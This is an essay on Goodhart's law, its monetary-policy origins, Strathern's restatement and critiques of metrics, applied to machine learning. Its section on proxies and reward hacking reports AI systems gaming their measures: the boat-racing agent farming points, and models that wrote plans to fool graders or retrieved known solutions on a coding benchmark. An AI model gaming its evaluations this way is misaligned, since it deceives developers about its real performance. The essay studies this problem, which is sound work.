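# How economists and social scientists have responded to machine learning's use of Goodhart's law

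## What Goodhart's law said in 1975 and how machine learning uses it

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, made the claim about the money supply in 1975. Most people now know it in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In machine learning, the law has become the standard explanation for systems that score well without doing what their makers wanted. Economists, anthropologists and historians have responded to this use of the law, including Goodhart, who published a paper on machine learning with the economist Christopher Hennessy in 2023.

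### The break in the money equations

Until 1971, the British authorities set ceilings on bank lending, and the big clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid on deposits. A reform that year, Competition and Credit Control, ended both. Officials now planned to manage the economy through interest rates and sales of government debt, and they needed a measure to guide how much to adjust them. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) traces how M3, a broad total of cash and bank deposits, went from "indicator" to "intermediate variable", meaning a quantity that officials try to move because they expect spending to move with it.

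They had some grounds for that expectation. Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, had published estimates of the British demand for money in 1970, and other Bank economists refined them. The basic equation ran

m* = a₀ + a₁y + a₂p + a₃r

where m* is the amount of money people want to hold, y is real income, p is the price level and r is an interest rate, all in logarithms. Actual holdings then close a fixed share of the gap to m* each quarter. If the coefficients stay put, officials can work the equation in reverse: they choose the growth in income and prices that they want, calculate the stock of money that goes with it, and set interest rates to get there. In March 1972 the Bank's Lionel Price judged such equations accurate enough to guide monetary policy.

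These equations were already failing. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted equations of this type to data from the end of 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 equation forecast too little money in nine of the ten, and in eight of those it missed by more than twice its standard error (the typical size of its errors over the earlier period). The forecast of companies' M3 holdings for the third quarter of 1973 was off by over 11 per cent. The equation for M1, a narrow total that leaves out time deposits, missed by more than two standard errors only twice.

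Hacche put most of the blame on the reform. With the cartel gone, banks competed for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. Private holdings of these certificates outside the banks rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months. Companies moved funds into M3 because of the interest these deposits now paid. At times a large firm could borrow from its bank and redeposit the loan at a higher rate, which raised M3 without changing what the firm spent. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates to the equation, the fit improved, but not enough to explain the whole error.

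The firms that inflated M3 were seeking a better return on their cash, not gaming a target, since Britain had no published money target until 1976. The episode is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because officials began to rely on M3 just as they restructured the banking system, and the British figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Goodhart had seen part of the danger. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalls that he and two colleagues wrote papers in the autumn of 1969 arguing that the Bank should not drop the ceilings and the cartel together unless it kept a power to limit what banks could bid for deposits.

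Goodhart reviewed the experience in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he called the years since the reform troublesome and drew from them some themes that might hold in other countries. One of these, made as an aside, was that any statistical regularity economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

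In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account published on a central-banking blog, Goodhart describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had noticed that, across countries, the relationships seemed to break down worst for whichever monetary aggregate the authorities had picked. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for the line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

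Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about a relationship between two quantities. In 1973 the Bank could still count M3, but it could no longer infer much about incomes from it.

### Lucas and Campbell

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's aside lacked. He argued that relationships in past data change when policy changes, because people adjust to the policy. Suppose that prices and wages usually rise by 2 per cent a year. In some years prices unexpectedly jump by 5 per cent, wages lag behind, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. An economist who studies the record finds that unemployment falls when inflation rises, so the government decides to run inflation at 5 per cent every year. Workers notice and ask for 5 per cent, and the extra hiring disappears. The economist had read the record correctly, but the relationship held only when inflation took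 people by surprise. Hacche's companies, which put their cash elsewhere once the rules on deposits changed, fit the same pattern.

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is rather more general. Lucas was concerned with the people a policy is meant to influence. Goodhart also considers the authorities, who like to show that they have met the targets they set. To do this, they may change their own behaviour or ignore it when a firm they regulate manipulates its figures.

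Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a related claim about public statistics. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the activity it is meant to track. For example, school test scores are a fair guide to what pupils know when little depends on them. If a school's funding depends on the scores, teachers drill the test, which makes the scores a poorer guide and the lessons worse. Goodhart's sentence does not cover the second effect, the harm to the lessons. Jeffery Rodamar argued in the statistics magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came first, since versions of his law date to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, said only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence,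 but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, agrees that he came first and treats the two discoveries as independent. Rodamar's dates seem to establish that Campbell was first with the general idea that using indicators to make decisions spoils them, but Campbell's wording does not cover Goodhart's narrower point about forecasting relationships.

### Proxies and reward hacking

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. In the simplest case, developers have examples with known answers and define a loss function, which grows as the model's answers get worse. A program then changes the numbers little by little to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In both cases, a quality that the loss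 or reward leaves out has no direct influence on the result.

Developers usually cannot write what they care about as a formula, so they train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some common proxies, such as user ratings for helpful conversation and passing automated tests for working code. Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy in a way the designers did not intend.

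OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a famous early example, an agent that the company had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progressing around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

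People apply Goodhart's law here because a high score and a finished race went together among human players, but stopped doing so once training optimized the score. The same can happen without a game or a reward. Rogero's examples include a model that John Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model had learned to detect which hospital a scan came from, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

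How general the problem is depends on which behaviours are possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, calls a proxy unhackable if raising expected proxy reward can never lower expected true reward. If the model can adopt any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including policies that choose partly at random, then two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so offers no guidance. Roughly, this is because expected reward is a weighted sum over the situations that a policy leads to, and unless two such sums always rise together, some small shift in the weights raises one and lowers the other. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs exist. The theorem shows that nearly any proxy can mislead in principle, but it does not show whether training will find the behaviour in which the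 proxy misleads.

Rogero reports that by September 2026 the exploits had grown from accidents like the boat's into multi-step plans, and that models sometimes wrote in their working notes how they would fool a grader. When the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, the auditing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed.

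### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant tried to clarify what people mean when they invoke the law in such cases. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and who keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. The link between M and G can then fail in four ways.

The regressional kind comes from noise. If M is G plus random error, selecting for a high M also selects for lucky errors. If skill and luck vary equally in a hiring test, for example, candidates who score 20 points above average have, on average, only 10 points of extra skill. The employer still does better with the test than without it, but any inexact measure has this shortfall.

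In the extremal kind, selection reaches conditions where the old relationship does not hold. For example, wind speed varies with height in a regular way near the ground, but extrapolating that rule above the atmospheric boundary layer gives the wrong answer. The boat in its lagoon probably fits this kind best, since human racers had not played that way.

The causal kind arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link. A planner who measures the wind in an area and then fills it with windmills may slow the wind the plan relied on.

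In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as adversarial.

Goodhart's own case fits two of these categories. The break was causal because the Bank's reform altered the system it was measuring. It was also partly adversarial because firms seeking better interest rates widened it, although none of them was trying to distort M3. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what the earlier writers discussed, because nobody had stated the older laws formally.

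### People gaming a model, and a model gaming its measure

Only the adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. The Lucas critique and Campbell's law are entirely about such parties. Writers on machine learning use the term "Goodhart's law" both for cases where people respond to a model and for cases where no one does.

Suppose a bank grants loans using a model that predicts repayment from covariates, which are input variables such as the number of accounts an applicant holds. Applicants who want loans learn which covariates count and, with some money or effort, open or close accounts to improve their scores, but their chance of repaying stays the same. The model stays fixed while the data shift in response to it. The bank's forecasts were good on the old data but get worse once the bank acts on them, much as Lucas would have expected.

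In the boat race, a model games the measure its developers train it on. The scoring rule stays fixed, no person reacts to it, and the model's behaviour changes because training reinforces whatever scores well. "Gaming" is a figure of speech here, since the agent has no concept of a race to cheat at. The score already differed from what the developers wanted before training began.

The remedies therefore differ. The bank has to work out what applicants can change and how much money or effort each change would take. Clark and Amodei proposed changing the source of the reward, for instance by training the agent to imitate human players or by having people rate its attempts. The agents of 2026 are harder to classify, because a model that writes out a plan to get past its grader is still the product of a training measure but is also being judged, like the loan applicant.

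## Strathern's sentence and how it came to be credited to Goodhart

### An article about university audits

The sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article about British universities that Strathern (1997) adapted from a lecture she had given that March at Girton College, Cambridge. She was writing about the spread of procedures for evaluating performance, which the accounting scholar Michael Power had called the "audit explosion". The Committee of Vice-Chancellors and Principals had audited Cambridge in 1992. National assessors inspected teaching department by department, and the Research Assessment Exercise rated research.

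Strathern traced these procedures to the universities' own examinations. Written and oral exams took hold at Cambridge in the eighteenth century, and a 1792 proposal called for a numerical mark for every answer, so that examiners could declare the best candidate "Number One". Marks let examiners rank people, and written papers left a permanent record for others to inspect. Once examiners could measure performance, they could also set targets for it, and Strathern wrote that "with measurement came a new morality of attainment".

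She took much of this history from Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, distinguished accountability from responsibility. Responsible people answer for duties defined as theirs and take care of what others have put in their charge. Hoskin saw accountability as a modern invention which, in Strathern's summary, arose when written exams marked with numbers combined with a confusion of "is" and "ought". A mark describes what a student did, but if teachers come to see a higher mark as an improvement and to expect it, the mark also becomes a standard for the next student. According to Hoskin, people in Britain first put this into words around 1800, as "the awful idea of accountability".

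Strathern's sentence belongs at this point in the argument, where a description turns into an expectation. Her example is the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more people expect a 2.1, she wrote, the less well it distinguishes one student from another. An employer learns something from the grade if a third of students get at least a 2.1, but very little if nine in ten do. This can happen without any cheating, and even if students know more than their predecessors did.

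Strathern then described how examination moved from students to institutions. In the 1990s, teaching assessors looked less at what students knew than at a department's arrangements for teaching and examining them. Research assessors rated published work but also gave credit for a good "research culture", which Strathern compared to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils into the exam. In *Missing the target*, a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, she objected that indicator procedures "themselves generate activities", since universities pour resources into performing well on them. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), she wrote that audits seem to test how productive academics are, although "everyone knows" that they test how amenable academics are to audit.

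Strathern's argument is a historical interpretation, not a statistical finding. She worries mainly that auditing harms the work being inspected, which is closer to Campbell's law than to anything Goodhart said about money.

### How Goodhart got the credit

Strathern wrote that Hoskin called the idea Goodhart's law, after an observation by Goodhart about the instruments of monetary control. Her reference list includes Hoskin's chapter but nothing by Goodhart, so she probably knew the law only secondhand.

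Hoskin's chapter already used the law in its new sense. It opens by defining Goodhart's law as the claim "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and calls it one of the overriding laws of the time. Strathern tightened the wording. Only a few years earlier, the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a popular British reference book, had still tied the law to finance, explaining it by the ease with which financial institutions invent new kinds of assets.

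That detail comes from a web page by a Cambridge mathematician, Michael McIntyre, who gave the credit accurately. McIntyre (2000) quoted Goodhart's own statement from one of his books and then wrote that Strathern, "following Hoskin", had restated the law more succinctly and more generally. McIntyre also compared the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison is misleading because Goodhart was warning about control, and the Bank of England had measured the money supply for years without upsetting its relationship with incomes.

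Later writers often dropped the intermediate names and credited the measure-and-target idea directly to Goodhart. In *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, the British economist John Kay (2012) wrote that Goodhart had suggested that any measure adopted as a target loses the information content that made it seem relevant. The *Goodhart's law* entry on the old wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared, used nearly the same phrase.

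Strathern's sentence was already being miscredited to Goodhart when machine learning researchers took it up. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped set the field's agenda, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave a close variant of the sentence, with "metric" in place of "measure", and said that economists know it as Goodhart's law. But their explanation of the problem is closer to what Goodhart wrote in 1975. A designer chooses an objective that seems highly correlated with doing the task, and the correlation breaks down once a system optimises the objective hard. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded according to how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.

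Economists writing about machine learning have also credited Strathern's sentence to Goodhart. In 2020, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who ran a field experiment in Kenya on people gaming a model, presented it as Goodhart's own remark from 1975. The data scientists Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, who criticise AI's reliance on metrics, cited Goodhart (2015) and Strathern together.

More recent papers are more careful about attribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, still open their abstract by quoting Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law, but their introduction traces it from Goodhart's remark through Hoskin's reformulation to Strathern, who made it popular. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) dispute that AI test scores are evidence of general intelligence. They credit Goodhart with the point about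 statistical regularities in monetary policy and Strathern with generalising it, but leave out Hoskin.

### Goodhart on the popular wording

Goodhart does not seem to mind. *Goodhart's law*, the first-person account on the central-banking blog, appears to be a copy of an encyclopedia entry he published in 2015. In it he writes that Strathern "restated the same concept", and he quotes her sentence without correcting it. He had never expected people to use his "semi-jocular statement" regularly, let alone seriously. He thinks it spread because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique, and he says others made it a serious part of the social sciences. He refers readers to Wikipedia for Hoskin's contribution. The second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, published in 2025, also has an entry by Goodhart called *Goodhart's law*.

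He had another chance to object in June 2025, in an interview published by the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics. In Enria and Duarte Neves (2025), *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart*, Duarte Neves told him that his law "basically states that when a measure becomes a target", it stops being a good one, and asked how it applied to the ratios of capital and liquid assets that regulators require of banks. Goodhart accepted the premise and replied that an institution facing a target will inevitably change its behaviour so that the target constrains it less. He repeated his view that authorities also adjust matters to make their targets look successful. He answered "Exactly" when Enria, a former head of European banking supervision, suggested that supervisors might become laxer about the models banks use to calculate their own risks.

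This is strong evidence that Goodhart regards the popular sentence as a fair version of his idea. It is weaker evidence that the two sentences mean the same thing, because in both places he goes on to discuss how regulated firms and regulators behave, which neither sentence mentions. Later in the same interview he brought up artificial intelligence himself, but did not connect it to his law. He suggested that it could let banks send information to their supervisors almost in real time, and that supervisors could use AI models in their own work and step in only when something was obviously going wrong.

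### What changes between the two sentences

Goodhart's 1975 sentence describes the collapse of a link between two quantities. Strathern's sentence mentions only one, the measure, and leaves readers to supply what it measures.

The omission can matter in practice. The American economist Scott Sumner wants central banks to target nominal GDP, the total value of spending on a country's output at current prices. A reader of his blog, The Money Illusion, asked whether Goodhart's law refutes this, since nominal GDP would lose its significance as an indicator once the Federal Reserve targeted it. In *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, Sumner replied that the law concerns the relationship between an intermediate target and the policy goal. Suppose M2, a broad measure of money, has been highly correlated with nominal GDP. If the Federal Reserve starts to target M2 for that reason, the correlation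 is likely to break down. Targeting nominal GDP directly does not rely on that correlation. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, rules out both policies.

Her sentence also drops two qualifications. Goodhart wrote that a regularity "will tend to collapse", whereas she says outright that the measure stops being good. Goodhart also had in mind control by an authority, but the students and teachers in Strathern's example can make a 2.1 into a target without any policymaker.

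The second change also makes her version easier to use in other fields. It applies to exams and hospitals as well as central banks, and it does not require anyone to have observed a statistical regularity first. In OpenAI's boat race, no earlier data on the agent's behaviour had linked a high score to finishing, so "observed statistical regularity" fits the case poorly. The phrase is a much better fit for the bank that predicts repayment from applicants' accounts, because the bank starts from a pattern in past data. It is odd that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, whose problem resembles the bank's, use Strathern's sentence.

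Some later wordings restore part of what she left out. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, define Goodhart's law as the claim that a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy once it comes under optimisation pressure. Their example is a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, so a researcher splits one paper into three. This version again has two quantities, in this example the number of papers and the value of the research, and it still covers cases with no policymaker.

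"Good measure" remains ambiguous even then. A measure may be good because it tells cases apart or because pursuing it brings about what people want, and the two can come apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi work this out with a proxy M that equals the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

They model optimisation by keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m and then raising m. Among the remaining cases, they track the average of G and its correlation with M. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve and G varies more than ξ, the correlation falls towards zero as m rises, but the average of G keeps growing. They call this a benign Goodhart effect.

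Suppose that, in the hiring test that mixes skill with luck, the two are unrelated and skill has twice the variance of luck. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and skill is about 0.82. Among candidates who score more than three standard deviations above the average, it is only about 0.35, because their scores are so similar that luck accounts for much of the remaining difference. Yet the average skill of these candidates is about 2.7 standard deviations above that of the whole pool, so the test is still a good way to find the best candidates but a poor way to rank them. Strathern's 2.1 may be a similar case, if students who aim for the grade learn more in the process.

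The effect can also be much worse. In what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the weak form, the average of G stops short of its maximum however high M goes. In the strong form, G falls towards its minimum. In their example of the strong form, the goal rarely takes extreme values, the error often does, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The highest values of M then come almost entirely from error, so selecting harder for M leaves less of G. These results concern idealised distributions, and which of them resembles a real training run is an empirical question. But they do show that people should not necessarily stop aiming at a measure just because it has lost information.

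### Davies's objection

Dan Davies, a British writer on finance, thinks the popular sentence has taught people the wrong lesson. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies reasons that Goodhart, who worked for a central bank, could hardly have meant that setting targets is a bad idea in general. Davies also doubts that anyone can seriously oppose all targets. In an organisation too large for a manager to keep in their head, people have to produce numbers, and somebody has to act when those numbers stray too far from normal. Rejecting this is, in his view, close to saying that results should not influence what people do next.

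Goodhart's career offers more support for Davies's point than Davies mentions. According to the biographical note in Enria and Duarte Neves, Goodhart advised the Reserve Bank of New Zealand on inflation targeting in 1988, thirteen years after he made his remark in Sydney.

Davies then offers counterexamples to the popular sentence. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Someone who wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections and still use that number to judge whether the campaign is working. Central banks now mostly target inflation itself, and Davies says the problems with this are different in kind from the one Goodhart met.

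He argues that in all these cases the target is the thing people care about, whereas the money supply had only moved along with what people cared about. (Davies says the measure that failed was M0, a very narrow total, when the Bank's trouble was with M3, but his argument does not depend on this.) He reads Goodhart's law as being about policy based on proxies for the unobservable internal states of complex systems. He concludes that targets should be set for the thing itself, even when something related to it is much easier to measure. In his view, people who complain about "teaching to the test" should complain instead about "not testing for the outcomes you want".

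The conclusion fits the history of monetary targets well, and has some support elsewhere. *Notes on Targeting* (2023), by a commentator in New Zealand, says that intermediate targeting does not have a good record and that policymakers often drop it.

The counterexamples, however, owe their success to more than Davies allows. A thermostat reads the temperature at one spot on a wall, which is a proxy for room temperature. It works because the heating can hardly warm the sensor without warming the room. If the sensor were directly above a radiator, the target would fail. A smallpox campaign similarly depends on reported infections, and the count would become unreliable if local officials lost money for every case they reported. Waiting times in hospital emergency departments, an example from *Notes on Targeting*, show how this happens. Patients care about the wait itself, at least in part. Hospitals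 that face a waiting-time target hold patients in ambulances outside, before the clock starts, so recorded times improve while patients wait as long as before. Davies accepts that targeting the right thing can still fail because people can game it, but he treats that as a separate and more general problem.

A proxy can also be a sound target if the usual ways of raising it advance the goal. The American economics blogger Noah Smith, whose objection appears in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, calls Goodhart's 1975 sentence "obviously false". Communities that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, and Smith says the correlation still holds after governments promoted hand-washing. Hand-washing is only a means to health, but it works as a target because it prevents infection. Firms, by contrast, could add to M3 by redepositing borrowed money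 without spending any more.

Davies's advice is hard to apply to training rewards. In the boat race, the developers could have rewarded finishing, which the game can detect. But an untrained agent almost never finishes a race by accident, so that reward alone would give the training very little to reinforce. Points along the course give feedback much earlier, which makes them useful for training, but they also let the agent score in the lagoon without finishing.

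Most of what developers want from a language model is hard to observe directly. They can ask people to rate how helpful an answer was, but a rating records what someone thought at the time, and that person may have missed an error. Even for code, which either works or fails, automated tests check only some of the situations a program will meet, and the tests themselves can be wrong. Landgrebe and Smith describe an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems, and some tests rejected code that worked. The auditors had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Still, a model trained on such tests would learn to satisfy them, including the wrong ones.

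Davies's advice works best when the goal is observable but slow or expensive to measure, like inflation or finishing a boat race. But his own description of Goodhart's law is about states that nobody can observe directly, and those can't be targeted directly. Developers who want helpful answers have to choose among proxies. They can still ask how easily a model could raise each proxy without being more helpful, which depends on what the model can do.

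## Muller and other critics of metrics in data scientists' essays

### Metric fixation

Jerry Muller, an American historian of capitalism, became interested in metrics much as Strathern did, by being subject to them as an academic. The Catholic University of America, where he taught, introduced new measures of student achievement, which he thought added nothing to the grades students already got. He later wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), which covers performance measurement in schools, universities, hospitals, police forces, armies, businesses and charities.

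Muller calls his subject "metric fixation". In the first chapter, which Barnes & Noble reproduces as *The Argument in a Nutshell*, he describes it as continuing to believe, despite bad results, that standardised numbers can replace judgment built on experience, that publishing the numbers shows whether an institution is doing its job, and that the best way to motivate staff is to tie their pay or reputation to the numbers.

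Muller finds an early case in Victorian Britain. In 1862 Robert Lowe, the Liberal MP who oversaw education policy, proposed that inspectors question every pupil once a year in English and arithmetic, and that schools lose a little of their grant for each pupil who failed or was absent. Matthew Arnold, the cultural critic and an inspector of these schools, predicted that poor children would often miss the inspection, so the scheme would take money from the schools that taught them.

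Muller's second chapter lists flaws that recur wherever organisations rely on metrics. Some distort the information even when nobody cheats. Organisations measure whatever is easiest to measure, or measure one simple thing when the job has many parts. They count what they spend instead of what they achieve. They also strip out context to make figures comparable, which makes the figures look more certain than they are.

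The other flaws are ways of gaming. "Creaming" means avoiding difficult cases. Muller gives an example in SAP's *Stop metrics mania*, an undated interview on the software company's website. After New York State began to publish the success rates of individual heart surgeons, mortality fell, which he attributes to surgeons becoming less willing to treat high-risk patients. Organisations can also lower the standard, as when airlines improve their punctuality by lengthening scheduled flight times, or leave out awkward data, as when police forces book felonies as misdemeanours. The most extreme form is cheating. When American law raised the stakes of school tests, teachers and principals in many cities changed pupils' answers.

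Muller states Goodhart's law as "Any measure used for control is unreliable", and takes it to mean that people will game any measure that carries a reward. In the case Goodhart described, the firms that increased the money supply measure M3 were not gaming a target. Muller's argument is closer to Campbell's law, which he also quotes, because he cares most about how rewards affect people's work.

Muller does not oppose measurement. In his Wall Street Journal essay *A Cure for our Fixation on Metrics*, he suggests questions for anyone choosing a metric, including how closely the thing to be measured resembles inanimate matter. Measurement works well in the natural sciences and engineering, but people know they are being measured and can react, and they react more when rewards and punishments follow. The reaction need not do harm. In his book, Muller adds that people who agree with the goals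 behind a reward tend to react in ways that make the measure more valid.

Muller also asks what a metric is for. A police force can use crime figures to decide where to send patrol cars or whether to promote a precinct commander, and only the second use gives the commander a reason to distort them. He also wants the people who do the work to help design the measures. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 131*, he credits standardised metrics with countering some kinds of prejudice, and says problems often start when organisations combine them with reward, punishment and publicity.

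Organisations find it hard to use a metric for diagnosis without also using it for reward. Manheim describes the Year 1 phonics check, a British reading test that its developers validated for spotting children at risk of reading problems. It quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools.

Muller himself calls the case studies in his book suggestive rather than definitive. *Measure for Measure*, a review in Undark, criticizes him for depending too much on anecdotes and describes the ten-step checklist at the end of the book as its most valuable part. The cases show that metrics can fail in many ways, but not how often they fail or whether the unaided judgment that Muller prefers would have done better in the same places.

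### Muller's readers in data science, and his view of AI

In *Book Report* (2021), the data scientist Emily Gorcenski agrees with Muller that bad metrics do damage, and has seen a data science team told to "derive five insights per quarter". But Gorcenski thinks Muller rarely asks why a particular metric failed, and calls his method for assessing metrics naive. The method leaves out feedback, and Gorcenski thinks people who use a metric should regularly check whether it still goes with the outcome they want. This criticism applies at least to the Wall Street Journal essay, which discusses choosing a metric at length but includes very little about monitoring it afterwards.

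Gorcenski finds the book's example of a proxy that worked its most interesting part. During the war in Afghanistan, the price of non-local produce was a good guide to a region's stability, because traders charged more when the roads were dangerous. Gorcenski wishes Muller had explained how to find proxies like this elsewhere. This one may have worked partly because traders set prices to cover their own risks and gained nothing by making a region look safe.

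Manheim, who writes about Goodhart's law in both AI and institutions, cites Muller in the 2023 journal version of his paper on designing metrics. He borrows the phrase "the tyranny of metrics" from Muller's title to describe what has happened to higher education. He also quotes a line from Muller's conclusion, that not all problems are soluble and "even fewer are soluble by metrics", although his reference number for the quotation points to a different book. When Manheim turns to AI, he relies on his own work with Garrabrant and on Thomas and Uminsky, and does not use Muller's account of AI.

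In Muller's interview with SAP, the interviewer told him that AI trained on photographs could diagnose skin cancer more accurately than experienced dermatologists, and asked whether data were starting to make decisions for people. Muller replied that this use seemed helpful. He thinks AI is at its best when it finds measurable variables that experts have overlooked, or when no one person has seen enough cases to develop an intuition. He doubts that algorithms can give a company vision or a sense of common purpose, and he expects a business that lets metrics determine what it does to become averse to risk. He did not mention gaming or Goodhart's law, but his answer is consistent with his remark about inanimate matter, since a mole does not change its appearance in response to a classifier.

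### Rachel Thomas's argument

Rachel Thomas, a data scientist at the University of San Francisco, wrote the essay that did most to apply this criticism of metrics to machine learning as such, and it does not mention Muller. It began as a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019), which starts from Strathern's sentence, observes that most current AI approaches optimise metrics, and concludes that AI heightens any risk that comes with optimising them. Thomas and her colleague David Uminsky expanded the post into a paper, and the journal *Patterns* published a version of it in 2022. The reference list of the 2020 preprint does not include Muller either. Muller and Thomas both discuss the fraud at the bank Wells Fargo and the teachers who altered test answers, but she took those cases from newspapers and the Harvard Business Review.

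Thomas and Uminsky (2020) write in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in deep learning, a measure is the target by definition. They quote a standard textbook, which defines training as finding the parameters θ of a neural network that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). The cost function is the loss function, usually with extra terms that discourage needless complexity. Thomas and Uminsky infer that AI probably heightens the risks of optimising metrics, and that Goodhart's law is becoming more relevant.

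The essayists also try to connect business metrics with mathematical ones. In mathematics, a metric is a rule for distance that must, among other things, never make a detour shorter than the direct route. Many loss functions don't meet this requirement. With squared error, the distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The argument doesn't depend on the mathematical definition, because the loss J(θ) is still a number that someone has decided to minimize.

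Thomas and Uminsky draw four principles from their cases, one of which is that any metric is just a proxy for what people care about. They illustrate it with work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the items in patients' medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The data recorded who had gone to a doctor, got the right tests and left with a billing code for stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model had largely learned to find people who use a lot of health care.

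Another principle is that people can and will game metrics. The main evidence comes from a 2006 study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood of targets in the English health service. To meet a target for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances, cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Officially, hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had waited less than four hours.

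The 21-point gap measures gaming only approximately, because patients may misremember how long they waited and probably start counting on arrival, regardless of when the hospital starts timing. But the survey was a valuable check, since it covered nearly the same thing and hospitals presumably had no target for the answers.

Bevan and Hood also sorted gaming into three types that economists knew from Soviet production targets. In the first, a factory director who expects next year's target to depend on this year's output beats the plan only slightly. In the second, performance crowds around a threshold. In the third, people hit the target by letting something unmeasured get worse, as the hospitals did when they cancelled operations.

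Thomas and Uminsky illustrate their third principle, that metrics overemphasise the short term, with Wells Fargo. The bank treated cross-selling, the number of products it sold to each customer, as a sign of lasting relationships. Under heavy pressure to raise the number, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

The fourth problem is specific to the internet. Companies treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what users want, but they collect this data on sites designed to be addictive, so it is poor evidence of what people would choose in a better environment. Thomas and Uminsky cite a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, which found tricks such as obstruction and misdirection on 11.1 per cent of them. They also cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares video recommendations to a school cafeteria that keeps reloading children's plates with sugary,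 fatty food because the children ate the last helping.

The cases of Wells Fargo's sales staff and the English hospitals did not involve a learning system. They support general principles about metrics, but they cannot show that AI makes the problem worse. That claim depends on the step from training to targets.

### Reacting to a metric

The difference between the two meanings of "metric" matters here because a hospital reacts to a waiting-time target, but a training example, such as a photograph of a mole, does not change when a model learns from it by minimizing a loss function.

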